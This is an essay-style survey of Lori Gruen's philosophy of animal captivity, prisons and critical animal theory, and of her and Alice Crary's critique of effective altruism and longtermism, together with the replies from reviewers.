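Gruen does not want to end every kind of captivity. Some activists would give up even pets, but she would rather improve people's relationships with animals. She thinks dogs and chimpanzees can live meaningful lives in captivity under the right conditions, but that whales and elephants cannot.

Sanctuaries do not always provide those conditions. National Geographic's *Sanctuary for retired lab chimps embroiled in dispute* describes complaints about Project Chimps in Georgia. A former veterinary assistant said a chimpanzee named Jermaine had a treatable foot wound that appeared infected days later because nobody had dealt with it promptly.

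Gruen has created two websites about chimpanzees in American laboratories. The First 100 is a memorial to the first hundred chimpanzees used in research in the United States, with photographs, historical information and a short biography of each. The Last 1000 follows the chimpanzees who were still in laboratories and, according to Wesleyan University's *Lori Gruen, PhD*, documents their journey to sanctuary.

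Gruen's argument is about what individual animals lose in captivity, so their names and histories matter, and a count of laboratory chimpanzees would omit them. Wesleyan University's *Gruen’s “First 100” Chimpanzee Stories Featured* (2011) includes John, a retired chimpanzee who lived at Chimp Haven, the federal sanctuary in Louisiana. He was blind in one eye after falling from a tree during his time on the rodeo circuit, and he came to the sanctuary from a biomedical laboratory.

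The biographies probably didn't end the research, though. CBS News points to a 2011 Institute of Medicine report, which found that scientific advances had made most chimpanzee research unjustified. In 2015, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, announced that it would retire all the chimpanzees it owned. Relationships between chimpanzees did affect how it carried out the plan. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported that some had stayed in Texas because they were bonded to a companion too frail to move.

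On 18 November 2026, the NIH announced that it would move its last chimpanzees from the Keeling Center in Texas to Chimp Haven, starting in early 2027. Prada's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (2026) counts 33 chimpanzees, while Lwiro Primate Fund's *Last Federal Research Chimpanzees Headed to Sanctuary* counts 34. Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026) reports that their poor health makes the journey risky. The NIH therefore faces a version of Gruen's dilemma.

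Other owners' chimpanzees are harder to count. An older CBS News report put the number in private laboratories at about 300, but some of them will have died or moved since. Who should pay for the care of former laboratory chimpanzees is also uncertain, according to National Geographic's *What do we owe former lab chimps?*

### Prisons and Carceral Logics

Gruen's comparison of animals with prisoners troubled some of her allies. Lori Marino, a scientist who had stopped working with captive dolphins, objected in 2011 that most people in prison had broken the law, whereas a dolphin is in a tank only because she is a dolphin. Gruen agreed about the dolphin but suggested that race may play a similar role in the prison system. Teaching in prison had convinced her that generalising about who prisoners are or what they did made no sense. She also asked whether even a horrible crime justifies taking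 away someone's dignity as well as their liberty.

By then she had helped start Wesleyan's Center for Prison Education. She told Marshall that teaching political philosophy in a maximum-security prison had renewed her excitement about the subject, because it helped students analyse their own incarceration and imagine other possibilities. She also taught a Wesleyan course on prisons, zoos, laboratories and sanctuaries. Drake (2016) reported that the students had turned one assignment into a public website.

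In *Carceral Logics* (2022), Gruen and the law professor Justin Marceau collected essays on human incarceration and animal captivity. A carceral logic is the assumption that more policing and punishment will make society safer. Animal groups often rely on it when they campaign for longer sentences for cruelty. Gruen and Marceau doubt that this helps animals much. Cruelty prosecutions can imprison a man who beats his dog, but they rarely affect a farm that lawfully keeps thousands of sows in crates. Supporters of prosecution can reply that the dog needs protection from that man now, even if prosecuting him does nothing for the sows.

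### Critical animal theory

In *Animal Crisis* (2022), Crary and Gruen developed these comparisons into what they call critical animal theory. Critical theorists try to expose how institutions, and the ideas that justify them, keep some groups subordinate, but Crary and Gruen think these theorists have wrongly left animals out. When Potter interviewed them, Crary said the book also draws on ecofeminism, and Gruen restated her view that ranking humans above animals helps to justify oppressing some humans too.

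They open each chapter with the experiences of particular animals. One chapter is about pigs and slaughterhouse workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2020 the virus spread quickly through American slaughterhouses, where people work close together. When plants closed or slowed down, farmers had nowhere to send pigs ready for slaughter. Some killed the pigs on the farm, at times by shutting off the ventilation so the barn overheated. The federal government pressed the plants to stay open, although workers were falling ill and dying.

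Crary and Gruen argue that the industry treated both pigs and workers as disposable. Someone concerned only with animal suffering might have asked for a gentler way to kill the surplus pigs, and someone concerned only with workers might have asked for masks and screens. Critical animal theorists look for the cause of both problems. Crary identifies it as a push for profit that turns animals into commodities and vulnerable people into replaceable labour. She fears that narrower reforms, such as cage-free farming, can strengthen the system by improving its image.

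The same pressure probably harmed both workers and pigs, but their interests are less aligned than the theory suggests. A slaughterhouse could protect its workers with sick pay and slower lines and still kill every pig. Closing it would spare pigs, but the workers would lose their jobs. Crary calls the apparent conflict between human and animal interests an illusion, because she traces the worst wrongs against both to "extractive capitalism". But the Soviet Union also had enormous pig farms, so abolishing capitalism would not be enough to free pigs.

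Crary and Gruen also criticise theories of animal rights. Some activists and lawyers want legal rights for animals, such as a right not to be held captive, and many scholars argue for moral rights. Others propose political rights, under which animals who live among people would be co-citizens and wild animals would be sovereign. Crary and Gruen find this last idea promising, and it has something in common with wild dignity. But they think existing political systems depend on human supremacy, so states did not leave animals out by accident, and animals cannot simply join as new members. Crary adds that most writers on animal rights take liberal capitalism for granted.

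A defender of rights could answer that states have already extended rights to people whose exclusion had been central to their economies, including enslaved people. Crary and Gruen suggest blocking roads to slaughterhouses, starting community gardens and setting aside wild spaces free from business, and they admit that the impact of direct action is often mainly symbolic. A legal right not to be held captive would do more for a gorilla in a zoo than these actions, if a court would enforce it.

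## The case against effective altruism and the replies to it

Gruen's doubts about reform put her at odds with effective altruists, who have funded much of it. They ask people in rich countries to give away part of their income. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, explains how they usually compare charities. For each possible gift, a donor estimates how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that by its probability and adds up the results. If one charity is certain to get 1,000 hens out of cages and another has a one-in-ten chance of freeing 50,000, the donor would choose the second, because it frees 5,000 hens in expectation.

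### Money for farmed animals

GiveWell and similar groups first applied this thinking to charities that help people. Animal Charity Evaluators, which began in 2012, rates charities that help animals. By its count, people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat that a shelter puts down. Yet farmed animals had received only a small share of donations to animal causes, so a new funder could have a lot of influence. One contributor to the 2023 book says effective altruist funders gave more than $144 million to animal welfare.

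They concentrated on two strategies. Campaigners pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, while companies and non-profits developed substitutes for meat. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their rankings. This probably helps explain why a rating mattered so much to small animal-advocacy groups. A donor with no time to compare charities could treat it as an expert's verdict.

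### From a funding complaint to a book

Crary published activists' complaints about these ratings in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). She called the ratings groups "king-makers" that took money away from some organisations and pushed others to change their missions. Activists often kept their objections quiet because they feared offending funders. She said the groups that lost out included sanctuaries, groups resisting factory farms in the global South, and vegan organisations that worked through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods.

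Animal Charity Evaluators gave nine groups its two highest ratings in 2019. Eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluators said they had more confidence in their estimates of short-term improvements than in those of long-term change. Crary saw a bias towards whatever is easiest to measure.

Gruen had already published a reply to this kind of criticism in *Critical Terms for Animal Studies*, a 2018 volume she edited. In it, Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo argued that effective altruists should also assess social movements, using history and political theory where trials and statistics fall short. Crary thought this did not go deep enough. Drawing on Murdoch and Philippa Foot, she argued that people can recognise what matters morally only from an engaged point of view, so anyone who tries to judge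 from a detached one will misread an injustice. But engaged people also disagree, including about animals, and Crary needs a way to tell which of them is right.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of effective altruism's biggest funders, declared bankruptcy. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, recounts that William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, had advised FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, to earn a lot of money and give it away. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation.

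On 12 December 2022 Adams, Crary and Gruen responded with *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, an article on OUPblog, the blog of their publisher, Oxford University Press. They argued that cryptocurrency scandals had started to expose the movement's dangers. "Predictably" is a strong word, since Crary's 2021 warning that effective altruists were too comfortable with capitalism fell short of predicting the fall of FTX. The bankruptcy also has no bearing on whether cage-free campaigns help hens.

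*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* followed in 2023. It has seventeen chapters by activists, lawyers, farmers, theologians and philosophers. Eleven of the chapters draw on animal ethics.

### "The Change We Need"

Gruen wrote the last chapter, about the choice between reform and revolution. Pettigrew compares this to a quarrel among German socialists, in which Rosa Luxemburg attacked Eduard Bernstein for giving up on revolution in favour of gradual improvement. The argument is that the present social system causes much of the suffering effective altruists want to relieve, and that their favoured projects leave that system in place. If these projects also make the system more bearable, they may help it last, which would prolong the suffering they were meant to reduce. Pettigrew traces this framing of the criticism to a 2019 article by Antonin Broi and calls Gruen's chapter excellent.

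Gruen also argues that effective altruists cannot recognise injustice as bad. She cites MacAskill's remark that the movement was unlikely to focus on correcting an injustice if its members believed they could do more good overall by doing something else. In her view, someone who would knowingly leave an injustice in place to do more good overall has not understood what is wrong with it.

Gruen's other complaint is that effective altruists' priorities "marginalize some of the most committed activists and their work". This argument is incomplete, because every funder turns away committed people. She has to show either that these activists would have achieved more than the groups that got the money, or that donors owed them support for some other reason.

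Gruen's position is more moderate than Crary's in one respect. Because Gruen is committed to both well-being and justice, she can object that effective altruists leave justice out of their calculations. They could try to meet that objection by counting injustice as a bad outcome. Crary objects to the calculations themselves, so she would be satisfied only if effective altruists abandoned the method.

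### Care, sanctuaries and the voices of the oppressed

In their introduction, the three editors say that effective altruism is at odds with many liberation movements, which develop their strategies by first listening to oppressed people. Pettigrew partly agrees, since effective altruists put great effort into measuring years of healthy life and much less into asking people what they want. However, GiveWell long recommended GiveDirectly, a charity that simply gives cash to very poor families.

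Local people also know things that a distant evaluator can miss. Brenda Sanders, who promotes veganism in Black communities in the United States, and Simone de Lima, who writes about Brazil, point out that many of the people they want to reach cannot afford imitation meat and live far from any shop that sells it. Pettigrew accepts this but rejects the stronger suggestion that belonging to a community reduces the need for evidence of effectiveness. He argues that societies are complicated and that even the people a society harms cannot easily see what causes what.

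Listening to those affected is a difficult rule for animal advocates to follow, because animals can't help plan a campaign and slaughterhouse workers may not want to lose their jobs. Pettigrew observes that animal advocates have always tried to change people's attitudes rather than follow them.

The editors object that effective altruists treat care for sanctuary animals as a mere means when they fund a sanctuary because it does some further good, such as inspiring visitors to support other animal charities. Rachel McCrystal, who runs a sanctuary, writes that she would have taken in a goat named Fred "in a second", even at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars over his lifetime. Fred had escaped from a slaughterhouse and come back to let other animals out.

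In *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Chappell (2023) replies that a donor who refuses to help more animals indirectly is ignoring the suffering of those animals, who are just as real as the ones in the sanctuary. He thinks the book shows a bias towards identifiable victims. He is right about the numbers, since the money spent on one goat could help a great many hens. Gruen's work on captivity suggests a better defence of funding sanctuaries. Humans bred and confined sanctuary animals, who can no longer manage without care, so people may owe them that care. It would not follow that every donor has to fund it.

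### Whether injustice counts

Chappell replies to Gruen's charge about injustice that refusing to give injustice absolute priority is not the same as denying that it is bad. Similarly, a doctor can treat a heart attack before a broken arm without thinking that broken arms are harmless.

This defeats the inference Gruen draws from MacAskill's remark, but it does not settle what effective altruists think is bad about injustice. MacAskill might think that an injustice is bad in itself but can be outweighed by other goods, or he might count only the suffering it causes. On the second view, a painless injustice would not matter at all, and Gruen's complaint would be fair.

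The difference matters when someone is owed something. An employer who owes a cleaner £4,000 in unpaid wages could do more good by sending the money to a malaria charity, but almost everyone would say he must pay the cleaner. Crary uses cases of giving people what they are owed to argue that acting justly does not produce a worse result that then needs excusing. Some defenders avoid the problem by limiting effective altruism to beneficence, the duty to help others, and leaving debts and promises to other parts of morality. On this view, the employer pays the cleaner first and then decides how to give away what is left.

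That answer works well for wages, but it helps less if the donor's whole fortune depends on exploitation, as several of the book's contributors believe, because then it is unclear how much of the money is the donor's to give. Chappell finds that picture of the economy implausible and thinks growth and technology have mostly been good. Much of the argument about injustice is therefore about capitalism, and the contributors mostly write for readers who already share their view of it.

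### Singer's mother and fifty children

When Singer's mother had Alzheimer's disease, he paid for her care. In 1999 an interviewer asked how this fitted with his philosophy, and he admitted that it was probably not the best use of his money. Adams thinks he was right to pay and wrong to be embarrassed. In her chapter she says he could have explained that he cared about his mother and had a responsibility to help her.

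Pettigrew puts the average cost of nursing care in Britain at about £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years. By effective altruists' estimates, that sum would prevent the deaths of about fifty children, at £4,000 each. Pettigrew, who watched his own grandmother suffer in a nursing home for ten years, doesn't say that Singer did wrong, but he says it is understandable that the figures made Singer hesitate.

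The calculation works even for someone who is far from impartial. If a donor gives his mother's interests ten times the weight of a stranger's, her comfort still has to be worth more than five children's lives for her care to be the better choice. Pettigrew therefore denies that effective altruists need the strict impartiality that the editors attribute to them and that Gruen questioned in her 1999 essay. Under most ways of weighing benefits, a large enough benefit to strangers can outweigh a smaller one to family.

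Adams can reply that a son who does this calculation has already failed his mother. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar objection to utilitarianism, which Pettigrew takes to mean that a utilitarian can never commit himself unreservedly to anyone. Pettigrew says he wouldn't mind if his family chose to save fifty lives over helping him, provided the choice hardly ever came up. But people in rich countries face it all the time, because a few thousand pounds can save a life elsewhere. He concludes that this may be a problem for utilitarianism and is no less of one for the ethics of care. If wealthy people mainly look after those close to them, who are mostly wealthy too, they keep the world as unequal as it is.

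Gruen cannot entirely avoid the calculation either, because entangled empathy extends to distant people, so the fifty children have some claim on her attention.

### Cage-free campaigns and the case for revolution

Effective altruists count cage-free campaigns among their successes. By the mid-2020s roughly 40 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from well under 10 per cent in the early 2010s, after companies made pledges and several states passed laws. A hen in a cage-free barn can walk, spread her wings and usually perch and nest. But she still lives among thousands of hens in a crowded building, and the farmer will kill her when she lays fewer eggs.

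The book repeats the worry in *Animal Crisis* that such campaigns entrench the industry. The best argument for this comes from Andrew deCoriolis and colleagues, who discuss India, where factory farms have not yet displaced traditional ones everywhere. A well-meaning shopper in an Indian city buys cage-free eggs because animal groups recommend them. She doesn't learn that these eggs also come from factory farms, or that hens on traditional farms roam freely all their lives. Chappell dislikes most of the book but finds this chapter constructive. He sees it as evidence that a campaign can backfire in a particular place, which any effective altruist would want to know.

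The evidence for entrenchment in general is much weaker. One contributor argues that effective altruists' $144 million in spending must have failed because people ate more and more animal products while it was being spent. Chappell points out that consumption might have risen faster without the spending, and that cage-free campaigners are trying to improve hens' lives, not to reduce the number of eggs people eat. Crary is more careful, accepting that welfare reforms can lessen animals' pain and saying they might either hasten the end of factory farming or help to preserve it.

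Meat substitutes raise a similar uncertainty. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, a set of three reviews, the Oxford undergraduate Wyatt Radzin explains how a meatless burger could increase meat-eating. A family with one vegetarian child that might once have gone out for pasta can now go to Burger King, where the child has the meatless burger and everyone else has beef. Researchers could check how often this happens, but the example alone doesn't show that it outweighs the meals in which someone gives up beef.

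Vera Flocke, a philosopher who now helps animal rights groups raise money, criticises the reformers' theory instead of their results. Laddi interviewed her about her 2026 paper, *The Repugnant Conclusion of Effective Animal Altruism*, in a piece of the same name. Flocke considers the view that advocates should maximise animals' total welfare, measured as pleasure minus suffering. A thousand blissful chickens with a welfare of 100 each add up to 100,000, while ten million chickens whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, add up to a million. On this view, advocates ought to build more factory farms, provided the birds' lives are slightly better than nothing. Neither Flocke nor her opponents want these farms, and she presents the conclusion as a reason to reject the view.

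Critics reply that even cage-free hens on factory farms have lives worse than not existing. If so, a maximiser should want fewer of these hens. Flocke answers that research does not support this claim, though she concedes that evidence alone cannot settle how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. She also says her argument does not show which campaigns work best, and she has supported Animal Charity Evaluators. She objects to maximising, and someone can support cage-free campaigns simply because cages hurt hens.

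Pettigrew thinks effective altruists have less reason to dismiss revolution than they suppose. They often say they can't change the whole social system, but by their own method they don't need to be sure of success, because a tiny chance of an enormous improvement can be worth more than a small but certain one. Longtermists already accept this when they pay for projects that make a catastrophe very slightly less likely. A revolution can go terribly wrong, but the long human future that longtermists try to protect can too.

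This gives Gruen's side a way to argue with effective altruists in their own terms, but it requires revolutionaries to estimate their chances of success and the harm they might do. Many of the book's contributors distrust that sort of calculation. Pettigrew believes that reasonable people can disagree about the probabilities given the evidence. He suggests studying communes and other small experiments in living differently, which would give both sides at least some evidence to examine.

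### Objections from scholars and abolitionists

In *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a review written for teachers, Weltman complains that the authors barely engage with the best opposing work and never mention, for instance, Theron Pummer's "Whether and Where to Give". Pummer argues that even if people are free not to give at all, it can be wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another at the same cost. Anyone defending sanctuary funding needs an answer to this argument. Weltman also notes that the book doesn't discuss effective altruists' work for people alive today, so a reader could finish it without seeing anything wrong with distributing malaria nets.

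Weltman and Chappell often couldn't tell whether an author thought effective altruists had misjudged what works or were wrong to care so much about what works. Chappell also misread Matthew Halteman, who wrote the sixth chapter, and quoted him as asserting an objection that Halteman had only raised for discussion. When Halteman pointed this out, Chappell apologised and removed the passage.

Crary and Gruen returned to the meaning of effectiveness on a podcast in July 2024. Leese (2024), in *What's Effective Altruism and what are some alternatives?*, asked them whether people should measure acts meant to help others, and whether such acts are supposed to be effective for the helper or the recipient. This distinction bears on Chappell's harshest remark about the book, that its authors want animal charities to make their employees feel seen.

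Gary Francione, a law professor who wants to abolish all use of animals, criticizes the book from the opposite direction. In his review for Oxford Public Philosophy, he says most contributors ask who gets the money and ignore what it is for. He argues that because animals are property, their owners' interests will always come first and welfare laws will always be weak. After about 200 years of such laws, people use more animals than ever. He thinks any campaign that doesn't treat veganism as a moral duty gives people permission to keep exploiting animals, whoever runs it.

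Francione also denies that the movement needs much money. He calculates that if every vegan persuaded one other person each year, starting from an estimated 90 million worldwide, everyone would be vegan in about seven years. He admits this is unlikely, and the calculation mostly shows how fast doubling works. Still, he has found a real gap in the book, because redirecting grants to small activist groups would not by itself make their aims more radical.

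Some effective altruists have since moved further from Francione. Thom Norman, a co-founder of the fundraising group FarmKind, discussed its online calculator for donors on the podcast The Animal Turn (2025). FarmKind leaves vegan messages out of the calculator so that people who eat meat will give too.

### The coda on longtermism

The editors end the book with a coda, "Future-Oriented Effective Altruism: What's Wrong with Longtermism?" Longtermists argue that future beings matter as much as those alive now and will vastly outnumber them unless there is a catastrophe, so protecting the future is more urgent than most present causes. The editors reject this in broad terms. Weltman wanted them to say more, because he considers longtermism the most philosophically complicated part of effective altruism and the most objectionable in practice. Chappell thought the editors merely sneered at it.

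In his chapter, Halteman uses efforts to prevent a future AI disaster as an example of a long shot. He says a reasonable person might think the millions spent on them would do more good elsewhere, particularly in communities that industrial farming already harms, but could still want to spend something on the risk.

Crary made a fuller case against longtermism in her spring 2023 essay. Longtermists usually hold that adding a happy person makes the world better, so they consider extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Crary thinks the question of whether extra happy people improve the world is empty, and that asking it has made longtermists callous. She cites MacAskill and his fellow founder Toby Ord, who treat climate change as less pressing than engineered pathogens or hostile AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. But climate change is already killing people,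 many of them in poor and Indigenous communities. A longtermist could answer that governments and companies spend far more on the climate than on preventing engineered pandemics, so an extra donation may do more good against the neglected threat. A longtermist can hold this view without thinking climate deaths unimportant.

Singer partly agrees with Crary in this argument. He doubts that the present is a uniquely decisive moment and says that helping people out of poverty and into school would be worthwhile either way. Crary still rejects his version of effective altruism because she thinks that, even with its attention to present suffering restored, it would overlook the unjust institutions that cause that suffering.
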